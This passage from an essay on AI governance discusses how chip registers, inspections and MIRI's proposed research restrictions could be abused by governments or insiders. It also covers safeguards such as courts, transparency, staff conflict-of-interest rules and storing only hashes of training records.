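A government could misuse a chip register and a right of entry for other purposes. Officials could delay a training run by a company that had criticised them while letting a friendly competitor go ahead. Courts could help prevent this, as could a published record of how long each company waited for a decision. Inspectors who repeat a sample of Oakline's inference also need its customers' prompts, which may include medical questions or political opinions. The prompts should stay on the machines that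 do the checking, and no police force should be able to request them through the AI authority.

MIRI's proposal goes further because it would restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would ban. They would check for such research through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. A repressive government could use a list of those people to stop them from leaving the country. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could serve authoritarian ends, but they argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few company leaders would concentrate power far more. They suggest shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their argument depends on their forecast that superintelligence is near, so someone who doubts the forecast has much less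 reason to accept the surveillance.

Commercial abuse may be more common because it is easier to hide. Daley points out that even summary reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. An inspector who knew that Tarn's run had failed could sell that information or take a better-paid job with a competitor. The authority could ban its staff from owning shares in AI companies and from joining one for a year or two after leaving, though the second rule would make hiring even harder.

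The authority could also keep less information by holding only the hashes for runs that ended months ago and leaving the records with the operator until it has grounds to ask for them. A spy inside the authority would then find mostly hashes, which look like random characters. An operator that can't produce the records when asked has broken the rules, whatever the records contained.
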